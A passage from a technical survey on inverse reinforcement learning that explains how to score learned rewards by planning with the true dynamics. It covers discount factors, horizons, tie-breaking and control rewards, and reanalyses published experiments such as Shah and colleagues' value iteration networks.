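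They give an example with two actions. One leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives −1. In the expert's environment the good action sometimes fails and leads to the bad state, but in the learner's it always works. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, which looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. If the good action fails 10% of the time for the expert, the learner can match the expert's visits only by choosing the bad action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its return is then 7.2, instead of the 9 it would get by always choosing the good action.

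Viano and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a mismatch can cost:

loss ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the largest absolute reward. To get d, we sum the absolute differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest sum. In the example d is 0.2, so the limit is 18, which is ten times the real loss and equal to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. The limit also applies when a learner builds a simulator of the expert's environment and does inference in it. A simulator accurate enough to make the limit small would keep the loss small, though the example suggests that this could be much more accuracy than necessary.

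Viano and colleagues scored policies with the true reward under the learner's own dynamics, which are the true dynamics of the test environment. They scored the output policy rather than planning afresh from the learned reward, and in their example the two methods give different results. The learned policy chooses the good action 90% of the time, and a maximum entropy model can produce that behaviour only if the learned reward is higher for the good state. An exact planner using that reward would always choose the good action, so the EVD of the learned reward is zero even though the output policy loses 1.8.

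The same caution applies to their experiments, in which an expert in a grid world had up to a 20% chance of a random transition. The standard algorithm's return fell as the mismatch grew. Viano and colleagues also tested a robust version, which trains its policy against an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. The mismatch hurt this version much less, although it sometimes did slightly worse than the standard algorithm when the expert's environment had little noise. These results show that the robust method finds better policies under a mismatch, but not that it learns better rewards.

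### How much the error in the reward can grow

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a better model of the demonstrator guarantees a better reward. They describe the reward by a set of parameters θ and prove that, under two assumptions,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, a measure of how badly the model predicts behaviour. When the only mistake concerns the believed dynamics, they also prove that

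D ≤ 2 |A| R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Here |A| is the number of actions, and Δ is the gap between the dynamics the demonstrator believes and those the learner assumes, measured in the same way as d above. Together these results imply that the expected error in the reward shrinks to zero as the assumed dynamics approach the believed ones.

The first assumption is that a single reward fits the demonstrations best. The expert who always picks Safe violates it, because every penalty above the threshold fits equally well. The second is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, once raising some reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues consider this natural for many kinds of behaviour, but give a simple navigation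 task that violates it.

Without the second assumption, the guarantee fails badly. When actions are continuous, a tiny change in the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the observed actions can provably produce a squared error of more than half the maximum. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The optimistic result is compatible with this because it relies on extra assumptions, so the disagreement is about how often those assumptions hold.

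Even when they do hold, the bound is loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, it only guarantees that D is at most 100. At that value, the model could underestimate the probability of the demonstrator's typical action by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The bound is a reason to improve models of people, but it is too loose to estimate the error in a particular reward.

The experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds, the agent had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and the simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in their beliefs. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander with a policy trained to imitate ten people. But in each task the learner inferred only one number, the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, which leaves far less room for ambiguity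 than inferring a full reward function.

They scored the rewards by the distance between parameters, so they did not need scoring dynamics. They argue that the test environment is often unknown, and that some environments turn a small disagreement between rewards into a large loss. This is a good reason to avoid return when proving a general bound, but it is less relevant to a benchmark with a fixed test environment, where we can measure the loss by planning with T.

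### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the beliefs

One objection to inferring rewards with the demonstrator's beliefs is that nobody can observe those beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a policy can be split into a reward and a planning algorithm in more than one way, and beliefs about the dynamics are part of the planning algorithm. For example, a demonstrator who picks Safe 88% of the time may believe the odds are 0.6 and face a penalty of 10, or believe they are 0.9 and face a penalty of 70.

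More extreme explanations also fit. A demonstrator who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative in every environment, so observing more environments cannot tell them apart. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, since "maximise r" and "minimise −r" are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot distinguish the true decomposition from others that lead to high regret. They conclude that reward inference needs "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

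All of the methods above make assumptions of this kind. Herman and colleagues assume that the expert knows the true dynamics, which is more plausible for an experienced pilot than for a beginner. Chan and colleagues tell the learner which type of bias the expert has, and Hong and colleagues assume that the reward is identifiable. Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge.

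Reddy and colleagues' assumptions are easier to satisfy in practice. Their method needs some tasks with known rewards, and a demonstrator who acts nearly optimally given beliefs about the dynamics that stay the same across tasks. A researcher can ask someone to reach a marked square and reasonably assume that the person is trying to reach it. With only one task, however, any behaviour could be explained by a demonstrator who believes that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues rule this out by using several tasks with different targets, or by requiring the believed dynamics to resemble the true ones.

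The designer of a benchmark knows r*, and so can tell when such an assumption has led to a harmful reward. If the learner assumes the expert's beliefs are accurate when the expert in fact overrates Risky, every penalty the learner can infer is below 5. Planning with the true dynamics then leads to choosing Risky, which has a regret of 2. Outside a benchmark, researchers have to defend the assumption on other grounds.

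## Planning with the true dynamics, step by step

If an environment is small enough to list every state and transition probability, scoring a learned reward requires no learned dynamics model or approximate search. The inputs are the learned reward r̂, the true reward r*, the transition function T, the discount factor γ and the start-state distribution.

### The procedure

The first step is to freeze the learned reward. Many inference algorithms update a reward and a policy in turn, so the evaluator saves one copy of the reward at the end and uses only that copy. The evaluator discards everything else the algorithm produced, including its output policy and any learned model. As the last section's two-action example showed, an output policy can lose true return even when the learned reward has an EVD of zero.

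The remaining steps are to plan for r̂ with T, evaluate the resulting policy under r*, and put the result on a common scale:

```
PLAN(r):
    divide r by its largest absolute value, unless r is zero everywhere
    V(s) ← 0 for every state s
    repeat
        Q(s,a) ← Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s') + γ·V(s') ]   for every s, a
        change ← largest |max_a Q(s,a) − V(s)| over all s
        V(s)   ← max_a Q(s,a)                               for every s
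    until change < tol
    recompute Q from V
    return the policy that, in each state, picks with equal probability
           among the actions whose Q is within tie_tol of the highest

RETURN(π):
    solve V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) · [ r*(s,a,s') + γ·V(s') ]
    return Σ_s start(s)·V(s)

SCORE(r̂):
    G     ← RETURN(PLAN(r̂))
    best  ← RETURN(PLAN(r*))
    worst ← RETURN(PLAN(−r*))
    return G, best, worst and (G − worst) / (best − worst)
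```

RETURN solves one linear equation per state, so it involves no sampling. If there are too many states for that, you can estimate the return by running the policy in the environment many times and averaging the discounted sum of true rewards across runs.

States that end the episode must have a value of zero under every reward. A reward network produces a number for any input, so the code has to stop the agent from collecting learned reward after the episode ends.

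### A documented example

*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) describes such a procedure in enough detail to copy. The paper uses regrets to test a way of measuring the distance between two rewards. The test largely avoids planning errors because its random environments have only 32 states and 4 actions, so value iteration can find the optimal policy. The discount factor is 0.95, and each action has about five possible next states on average.

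For each reward, value iteration finds the best policy and, with the sign of the reward reversed, the worst one. Each policy then runs for 32 episodes, one starting from each of the 32 states, so luck in the starting positions cannot affect the comparison. An episode stops once γᵗ falls below 0.00001, which takes 225 steps. Later steps could add at most 0.0002 times the largest single reward.

Their regret for using r̂ in place of r* is

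normalised regret = [ G_r*( π*(r*) ) − G_r*( π*(r̂) ) ] / [ G_r*( π*(r*) ) − G_r*( π_worst ) ]

The regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If every policy has the same return, the denominator is zero, and they replace it with 1. They also compute the regret with the two rewards swapped and average the two results. Averaging makes the measure symmetric, as a distance should be, but a benchmark should use only the unswapped regret. The swapped version measures how well the truly optimal policy does under the learned reward, which doesn't matter for an agent that acts on r̂.

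Every step is worth copying except the rollouts. In an environment this small, RETURN computes the exact return by solving 32 equations. Sampled returns contain noise from the random transitions, which can make a regret slightly negative.

### A planner that looks three steps ahead

Many planners search only a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first action of the best plan, and then plan again. With this method, called receding-horizon planning, two equivalent rewards can get different scores.

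Suppose a robot stands in a corridor. A goal worth 10 lies five steps to the right and a goal worth 1 lies two steps to the left. Reaching either goal ends the episode. There is no discounting, and if two plans collect the same reward, the robot takes the quicker one.

With the true reward and a horizon of three steps, the planner can reach only the near goal, so the robot goes left and earns 1. Suppose we add potential shaping with Φ = 0 at both goals and Φ = 10 − 2 × the distance to the far goal everywhere else. Φ is zero at the start and rises by 2 with each step to the right. Moving right for three steps collects 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while walking to the near goal collects −2 + 3 = 1. The robot goes right, makes the same choice each time it replans, and earns 10 in true reward.

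| Planning horizon | True return with the true reward | True return with the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 or 10, depending on how the planner breaks ties | 10 |
| 2 to 4 steps | 1 | 10 |
| 5 steps or more | 10 | 10 |

The two rewards have the same optimal policy, so the difference comes entirely from the planner. If a path hasn't ended after H steps, its shaping terms sum to γᴴ Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). With discounting, the first term approaches zero as H grows. When the planner looks only a few steps ahead, that term remains and acts as an estimate of the reward still to come.

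Some planners include such an estimate on purpose. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the end of each plan so that a short plan can account for distant goals. In one test environment, a horizon of five steps did much better than a horizon of one, and eventually did as well as a horizon of nine.

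*Reward Tweaking* (2020) instead learns a replacement reward that leads a short-sighted learner to a higher true return. On one task, this raised the average return from about 3,200 to about 3,400. That is useful for training an agent, but in a benchmark an altered reward could then outscore the true one.

A potential can also make a short-sighted planner do worse. Suppose γ is 0.99 and Φ is 20 at the robot's starting square and the square to its left, and zero everywhere else. A five-step planner paces between those two squares forever and earns nothing. It would need a 73-step horizon to head for the far goal. So a horizon long enough for r* may be too short for a learned reward equivalent to it.

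Stopping value iteration too soon has the same effect as a short horizon. If the true reward in the corridor is multiplied by 10⁻⁸ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the largest change in the first sweep is 10⁻⁷, so the algorithm stops after that sweep. The resulting values let the robot look only two steps ahead, and the robot earns 1. PLAN rescales the reward before it starts to prevent this.

After rescaling, the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state has a return under the learned reward r̂ within 2γ·tol / (1 − γ) of the optimum. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that is 0.000038. This limit doesn't carry over to the true reward r*, because two actions can have almost equal values under r̂ and very different values under r*. A much smaller tolerance, such as 10⁻¹⁰, is therefore worth using. Each tenfold reduction adds about 45 sweeps at γ = 0.95 and 229 at γ = 0.99.

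### The discount factor

A low discount factor also makes a planner short-sighted. If the planner in the corridor uses 0.4, the far goal is worth 10 × 0.4⁴ = 0.26 at the start and the near goal is worth 0.4, so a planner using the true reward goes to the near goal and earns 1. A planner using the shaped reward still earns 10. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the planner uses the same discount factor as the shaping terms.

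People often choose a low discount factor deliberately, and with a learned model they may be right to. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor used for planning, γ, from the one used to evaluate the policy, γ_eval. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, planning with an estimated transition function loses no more than

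(γ_eval − γ) R_max / [ (1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ) ] + 2 R_max / (1 − γ)² × √( ln( 2 |S| |A| N / p ) / 2n )

Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of observed outcomes for each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal for the given reward under some transition function.

The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from the model's errors, and it grows with γ. When γ is zero, only immediate rewards matter, so barring ties there is just one candidate policy and errors in the transition function cannot change the choice. As γ rises, there are more candidate policies, and the planner has more ways to overfit by picking one that looks good only because the model is wrong. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement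 Learning* (2018) adds that the number of candidates seems to grow gradually, which makes the discount factor a practical way to control overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short trajectories and planned with value iteration. On average, the best planning discount factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best discount factor also rises when the learner gives more weight to prior knowledge of the true transition function.

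With the true dynamics there is no model error, so a lower discount factor only saves computation. Anyone who switches a benchmark from a learned model to T should therefore also restore the evaluation discount factor. If they keep γ = 0.98 when γ_eval = 0.99, the first term of the bound on the resulting loss is already 50 R_max, half of the largest possible return. The real loss may be much smaller, but it can differ from one reward to another. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied accurate models and found several properties that limit the loss, some of which depend on the reward alone. So using the same low discount factor for every reward doesn't make the comparison fair.

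A short horizon can still be right for inference. Shah and colleagues simulate a short-sighted demonstrator that heads for nearby rewards and never notices the largest one, and an inference planner should reproduce that behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that if maximum causal entropy IRL uses the wrong discount factors for the demonstrators, either no reward reproduces their policies, or one does but may not be the true reward. As with beliefs about the dynamics, inference should use the demonstrator's discount factor and scoring should use the benchmark's.

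### Search budget

Value iteration is too slow in large environments, so the usual substitute is a planner that samples possible futures from the simulator. The planner's search budget is the number of samples it may take before each action.

A longer planning horizon needs a larger sampling budget. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a planner that builds a search tree from sampled trajectories, on a rock-sampling task with an accurate simulator. They used budgets of 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 trajectories. An intermediate search depth earned the highest reward at each budget, and the best depth increased with the budget. A deeper search spreads the same number of samples over many more possible futures, so its estimates are less reliable. Extending the horizon can therefore lower a score even when the planner uses the true dynamics.

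*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) shows how much such settings can change a result. The study reproduced a planner with a learned world model on a two-room task, using three saved versions of the model. Across goal distances, the success rate ranged from 12% to 54% with the search budget in the original code, and from 14% to 80% with the budget in the original paper. Part of that range reflects differences between the three versions, but a success rate means little unless the goal distance and search budget are reported with it.

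The practical test for a reward benchmark is to double the planning budget and the horizon until the scores stop changing. Every reward needs this test, because the true reward may be easier to plan for than a learned one.

### Softmax temperature

A softmax planner produces the Boltzmann policies described in the first section. Its temperature is 1/β, and a higher temperature makes its choices more random. As the fork example showed, the score under this planner depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward.

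Accepting some randomness in the planned policy can avoid ties between equally good policies. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) infers rewards for members of very large populations. It scores a learned reward by computing a new policy for it with the known dynamics and comparing that policy's true return with the expert's. The planner maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so each reward has a single best policy given how the rest of the population behaves.

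Their own results show this drawback. When they changed the transition function and computed new policies, the policies for their learned rewards earned a higher true return than the policies for the true reward on three of the five tasks. On an investment task, the learned reward led to a return of −35.19 and the true reward to −35.87. This could not happen if the planner were exact and maximised only return. Variation between runs may explain part of it, but a planner that also optimises for randomness can produce it, because the policy it computes for the true reward does not maximise the true return.

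Yao and colleagues note that the policy becomes the ordinary optimal policy as the temperature falls to zero. A benchmark can set the temperature to zero from the start and handle ties directly.

### Ties

As in the fork example, the score of an all-zero reward depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule. Many programs take the first of several equally good actions. If "right" comes first in the corridor's list of actions, a robot with an all-zero reward walks to the far goal and gets a perfect score. If "left" comes first, it gets 1.

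PLAN instead chooses among tied actions with equal probability. The robot then wanders at random and reaches the far goal before the near one with probability 2/7, for an average return of 3.57. This result no longer depends on the list order, but a single average doesn't show how widely outcomes can vary.

Calculating the range of possible true returns is more informative. Two runs of value iteration on the true reward, using only the actions tied as best under r̂, give the highest and lowest returns. For the zero reward in the corridor, the range is 0 to 10, since the robot could also pace up and down forever. If the highest and lowest returns are equal, the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the return.

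This works when γ is below 1. Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the total reward, so a robot choosing between tied actions may never reach the goal. For instance, one step from the far goal, stepping back and returning still collects 10, so a robot that breaks this tie the wrong way could step back every time it gets close. The corridor example therefore needed a rule favouring quicker plans.

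The tie tolerance must be larger than the numerical error left by value iteration. With γ = 0.95 and a stopping tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, the error in the difference between two actions' values is below 4 × 10⁻⁹, so 10⁻⁸ is a reasonable threshold.

### Controls

Before scoring any learned reward, run some rewards whose results are predictable.

The true reward is the positive control, and under exact planning its score is the highest possible. It isn't enough on its own, because in the corridor the three-step planner scores 1 with the true reward and 10 with a shaped copy. The positive controls should therefore include rescaled and shaped copies, all of which should score the same as the true reward. Random shaping can be generated as Skalse and colleagues do, by drawing a number for each state from a normal distribution, multiplying them all by a random factor between 0 and 10, and using the results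 as Φ. If the copies score differently, the cause is probably the horizon, the discount factor, the temperature or the tolerance.

Random rewards are the negative control. The evaluator draws an independent random number for every transition, plans for the resulting reward, and repeats this with perhaps 100 different draws. The average score is the floor, and the spread shows how often an uninformative reward does well by luck. A uniformly random policy gives a different floor because it wanders, while a planner given a random reward consistently heads for some arbitrary target.

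Planning with a constant reward tests how the planner handles ties. With PLAN's rule, a reward of zero should score exactly the same as the uniformly random policy. The constant has to be zero if episodes can end. In the corridor, a reward of +1 per step makes the robot pace forever to keep collecting it, while −1 per step sends it to the nearest exit.

A benchmark can test the planner more sensitively by using mixtures of the true reward and a random one. Skalse and colleagues found that two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so they also generated 16 rewards at equal steps between each pair to get a wider range of regrets. With exact planning, the score cannot rise as the random reward's share grows, because the added weight can only make the planner give up true return for more of the random reward. If the score rises by more than the sampling noise, the planner is making errors.

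### Turning returns into scores

Shah and colleagues' percentage of the maximum return is easy to read, and it works well when returns are positive and a return of zero means the agent achieved nothing. It is misleading when returns are negative, because worse returns get higher percentages. In the sailing experiment from the first section, the best return was −11.76 and one method got −416.44, which is 3,541% of the maximum.

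The percentage also changes when the designer adds a constant to the reward. Suppose a task never ends, γ is 0.9, and two policies have returns of 7 and 9, where 9 is the maximum possible. The worse policy gets 78%. If the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, both returns rise by 10, and the worse policy gets 89%. Shaping the true reward can shift the percentage in the same way.

Scaling between the worst and best returns, as SCORE does, avoids both problems because an equal shift in every return cancels out. But a very bad worst policy can make a real fault in the reward look negligible, even if no sensible planner would choose that policy. If the fork in the first section had a third action that dropped the robot straight into the pit, for a return of −50, then the short way, with a return of 7 against a best of 9, would score 97%.

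A third option is to put the random policy at zero and the best policy at 100%:

| Behaviour | True return | Percentage of maximum | Scaled from worst to best | Scaled from random to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way at the fork with the third action | 7 (best 9, worst −50, random −11.33) | 78% | 97% | 90% |
| Near goal in the corridor | 1 (best 10, worst 0, random 3.57) | 10% | 10% | −40% |

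Only the last column shows that walking to the near goal is worse than wandering at random. But the values in that column also depend on the bad options, because a random policy sometimes takes them.

All of these scores become unstable when the returns they compare are close together. If the returns of the best and worst policies differ by little more than sampling noise, results from that environment cannot be used to distinguish good rewards from bad ones, and including them in an average mostly adds noise. Publishing the raw return for each environment alongside the best, worst and random returns is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever score they need.

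## Comparing inference methods with the scoring planner held fixed

Scoring every reward with the same exact planner lets us compare inference methods as well as rewards. But two methods seldom differ in only one respect. For example, one may have a more realistic model of the demonstrator but a less accurate inference planner, so the difference between their scores combines the gain from the better model with the loss from the worse planner.

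Shah and colleagues faced this problem when they asked whether a learner should assume a demonstrator's biases or learn them from data. To learn the biases, they needed a neural network as the inference planner, and a network plans less accurately than value iteration. They therefore used the network in every condition, measured its error in a separate test, and scored all the rewards with optimal planning.

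### The demonstrators

The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares with nonzero reward. The agent could move in four directions or stay in place, and a move sometimes sent it sideways instead.

Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators by modifying value iteration. One is optimal, and another is myopic, planning only a few steps ahead. Two discount hyperbolically, so they overvalue immediate rewards and can change their minds as a small reward gets close. The naive one doesn't foresee this and stops at the small reward, while the sophisticated one does and takes a longer, more dangerous path to avoid the temptation. The last two misjudge probabilities. The overconfident demonstrator thinks the most likely outcome of a move is more likely than it is, and the underconfident one thinks it is less likely. Each of the six also has a noisy version that chooses actions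 with Boltzmann probabilities, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

### A network that imitates value iteration

The inference planner was a value iteration network (VIN), a design from *Value Iteration Networks* (2016). It performs the sweeps of value iteration with the standard operations of an image-processing network. In the notation of *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), slightly simplified, each pass computes

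Qₐ(s) = Σ_δ [ Wₐ(δ) · R(s + δ) + Uₐ(δ) · V(s + δ) ]

V(s) ← maxₐ Qₐ(s)

Here δ runs over the steps to nearby squares, R is a map of rewards, and W and U are filters, or small tables of weights. If Uₐ(δ) is γ times the probability that action a moves the agent by δ, and W supplies the matching immediate rewards, each pass is one ordinary sweep. But the weights are learned, so they can also encode a distorted transition function. For example, a network that imitates the overconfident demonstrator can put too much weight on the intended square.

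The network only approximated value iteration. Its filters are the same everywhere on the map, so they cannot represent a wall that blocks a move in one place but not another. Shah and colleagues also used only ten passes. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he thought this horizon was too short for the network to represent optimal planning exactly.

He also described setting the weights by hand to find out why the network was learning badly. The original architecture could not represent optimal planning, and an extra layer fixed that. The hand-set network then chose the right actions but was still a poor inference planner, because it might give the best action a value of 3.3 and a worse one 3.25. A planner that always takes the highest-valued action would still choose correctly, but a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would choose the two actions 51% and 49% of the time. A scoring planner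 only has to rank the best action first, while an inference planner also needs the right gaps between the actions' values because it has to predict how often the demonstrator takes each one.

### Learning a bias or assuming one

Shah and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent. To make it reproduce the demonstrator's actions, they could adjust either its weights or the rewards while holding the other fixed.

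Their Algorithm 1 trains the network on 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards are known, then freezes the network and infers the rewards for another 1,000. Each demonstration is a complete policy for one grid.

Algorithm 2 works without known rewards. It first trains the network on 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent and infers a rough reward for each of the 8,000 demonstrations. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Starting from an optimal planner assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

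The alternative to learning a demonstrator's bias is to assume that the demonstrator is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Ordinary IRL algorithms do this with an exact planner, but Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour and used the network to infer rewards. This puts the methods that make these assumptions at a disadvantage, since anyone willing to make one could use an exact planner instead. But it means that the network's approximation error affects both sides of the comparison.

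The table gives the true reward obtained by optimal planning, as a percentage of the maximum, over ten runs with different random seeds. The two middle columns are averages of the published scores for individual demonstrators.

| Inference planner | Optimal demonstrator | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87.3 | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
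| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 73.9 | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, Algorithm 1 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, Algorithm 2 (joint training) | 88.5 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, Algorithm 2 (alternating training) | 86.2 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| Soft value iteration | 98.1 | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Among the networks, learning beats either assumption on average, mostly because it doesn't require knowing whether the demonstrator is noisy. Picking the better assumption for each demonstrator would give an average of 85.7%, less than a point below Algorithm 2 and about four points below Algorithm 1. Nearly all of Algorithm 1's lead over that figure comes from the noisy versions of the two hyperbolic discounters, where it scored 98.5% and 98.8% and the better assumption scored 77.3% and 74.5%. Learning a systematic bias helped a great deal in those two cases but gave almost no average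 benefit in the other ten.

The two algorithms' scores are harder to compare with each other because the algorithms differ in their starting point and data as well as in whether they know any rewards. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Excluding the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, Algorithm 2 scores slightly higher, at 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that its optimal starting point helps because most of the demonstrators are close to optimal.

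A learned reward can score a high percentage on these grids without being accurate everywhere. According to Shah, the optimal policy depends mainly on which square has the highest reward, although smaller rewards on the way matter too. This probably explains why assuming optimality works for biased demonstrators without noise. If they end up at the best square, the learner can find it. Positive and negative rewards are roughly balanced, so random rewards should earn about zero on average. Even the weaker methods therefore learned something useful.

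### Measuring the network's error

To find out how much the network hurt their results, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact inference planner and kept the scoring planner the same. Ordinary value iteration doesn't provide the gradients they needed, so they used soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation, log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

For the optimal demonstrator, they report 98.1% of the maximum return with the exact planner, 86.9% with Algorithm 1 and 86.2% with Algorithm 2. In their full results, however, 86.2% is the score of a variant that alternates between training the network and training the rewards. Algorithm 2 as they define it trains both together and scored 88.5%. With that score, it falls 9.6 points below the exact planner instead of 11.9, and their conclusion still holds.

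The network that assumes optimality is the closest match to the exact planner, because the two make nearly the same assumption about the demonstrator. It scored 87.3%, so the approximation alone lowered the score by about 11 points.

Soft value iteration beats Algorithm 1 on all six noise-free demonstrators, by about 9 points on average. Its average over all twelve demonstrators is lower, at 71.9% against 89.5%, because it does badly on the noisy ones. It loses on five of those six, and scores only 8.7% on the Boltzmann version of the optimal demonstrator, where Algorithm 1 scores 91.4%. For almost every demonstrator, its scores follow those of the network that assumes optimality, which suggests that it fails on noisy demonstrators because its assumption is wrong for them. The test on the optimal demonstrator therefore measures how much approximate planning lowers the score when the assumption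 is correct, whereas the overall average also includes the effect of a wrong assumption.

The overall average therefore depends on the mix of demonstrators, and half of them were noisy. With the same scores, Algorithm 1 would have the higher average if more than about 17% of the demonstrators were noisy. Otherwise, soft value iteration would.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. The results support this for noise-free demonstrators, for whom learning gained almost nothing over assuming optimality and exact planning gained 9 points. They don't settle it for noisy demonstrators, because the table has no row for an exact inference planner with a suitable noise model. Shah expects such a planner to do better than the network that assumes Boltzmann rationality. This is plausible, but the network's error could be smaller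 or larger for noisy behaviour.

The size of the loss also depends on the network. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) describes far deeper networks, so a loss measured with ten passes may not apply to current networks.

### What scoring with the learned network would have mixed together

Filan asked Shah whether the scores measured the learned planner and the learned reward together. Shah replied that they had optimised the reward "with the perfect planner, not the learned planner".

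If the learned network had been used for scoring instead, each score would have depended on the learned reward, the network's approximation error, and the demonstrator's bias, which the network is supposed to reproduce. A network that had learned the myopic demonstrator's planning perfectly would miss distant rewards even when given the true reward. An imperfect network would add other failures. For example, *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* reports that a trained VIN often gets stuck at a local peak in its own values and stops moving. The scoring planner would also have differed between conditions because the training data differed.

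Errors in the inferred reward and the planning network could also cancel out. Suppose the learner infers −r* together with a network that minimises reward. The pair would behave perfectly and get a perfect score, even though planning optimally for −r* leads to the worst possible behaviour.

Shah and colleagues' own data show how misleading the pair can be. They used each learned network and reward to predict the demonstrator's actions on new grids, which had the same rewards but different walls. They also tested versions of Algorithm 2 that skip the optimal starting point. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

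| Method | Actions predicted correctly by planner and reward together | True reward obtained by optimal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start, joint training | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Algorithm 2, joint training | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal start, alternating training | 63.0% | −4.2% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Soft value iteration | 25.7% | 98.1% |

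The method that predicted actions most accurately learned a nearly worthless reward, and the one with the best reward was the least accurate predictor. Joint training without the optimal start scored the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators. Training may have left the rewards close to their starting values and fit the data by adjusting the network instead.

The low figure for soft value iteration is surprising, since random guessing among five actions would get 20%. Many squares have several equally good actions, and a network can learn which one a demonstrator tends to choose, while soft value iteration cannot represent that preference. This may explain part of the gap. The table shows that a method can explain behaviour well with a reward that is useless to any other planner, but it reports prediction rates, not returns, so it does not show what each pair would have earned.

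### Reporting the reward and the output policy separately

Some users of an IRL method want only its output policy, so that policy should be scored too. Readers often can't tell from the name of the measure whether a study scored the output policy or the learned reward. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "expected value difference" for a policy optimal for the learned reward. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it for any policy, including a hand-tuned one.

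Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, avoid this ambiguity by reporting both EVD, which scores the learned reward, and "stochastic EVD", which is the regret of the output policy.

A Boltzmann policy can have higher or lower regret than the optimal policy for the same reward. In the robot example, its regret was higher when planning with the true reward and lower when planning with the reward that misses the pit. A stochastic EVD above zero therefore doesn't prove that the reward is faulty, and a faulty reward can have a fairly low stochastic EVD.

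Sanghvi and colleagues used these measures to compare inference planners. Maximum causal entropy IRL solves the whole planning problem again each time it updates the reward. The conditional choice probability (CCP) method, which comes from economics, estimates the expert's policy from the data and uses it to approximate the values instead of planning at each update. The nested pseudo-likelihood (NPL) method starts in the same way and then refines the estimate a few times. CCP trained 22 times faster than maximum causal entropy IRL on the MountainCar task and 103 times faster on the largest grid.

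The two measures are most likely to disagree on Obstacleworld, a grid with a path, obstacles and a goal. Sanghvi and colleagues report that, with few demonstrations, CCP and NPL did badly on stochastic EVD, on the likelihood of the expert's actions and on EPIC, a direct distance between rewards, but they do not list EVD. That omission would make sense if the rewards were good enough for an exact planner while the output policies suffered from a poor estimate of the expert. However, they don't say that EVD was good, so the omission is only a hint.

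On Objectworld, a grid with coloured objects, the two measures agree. Each measure was similar across all the methods, even though EPIC gave CCP a much better score than the others. The experiments used only three seeds for Obstacleworld and five for Objectworld, so small differences between methods would be hard to detect.

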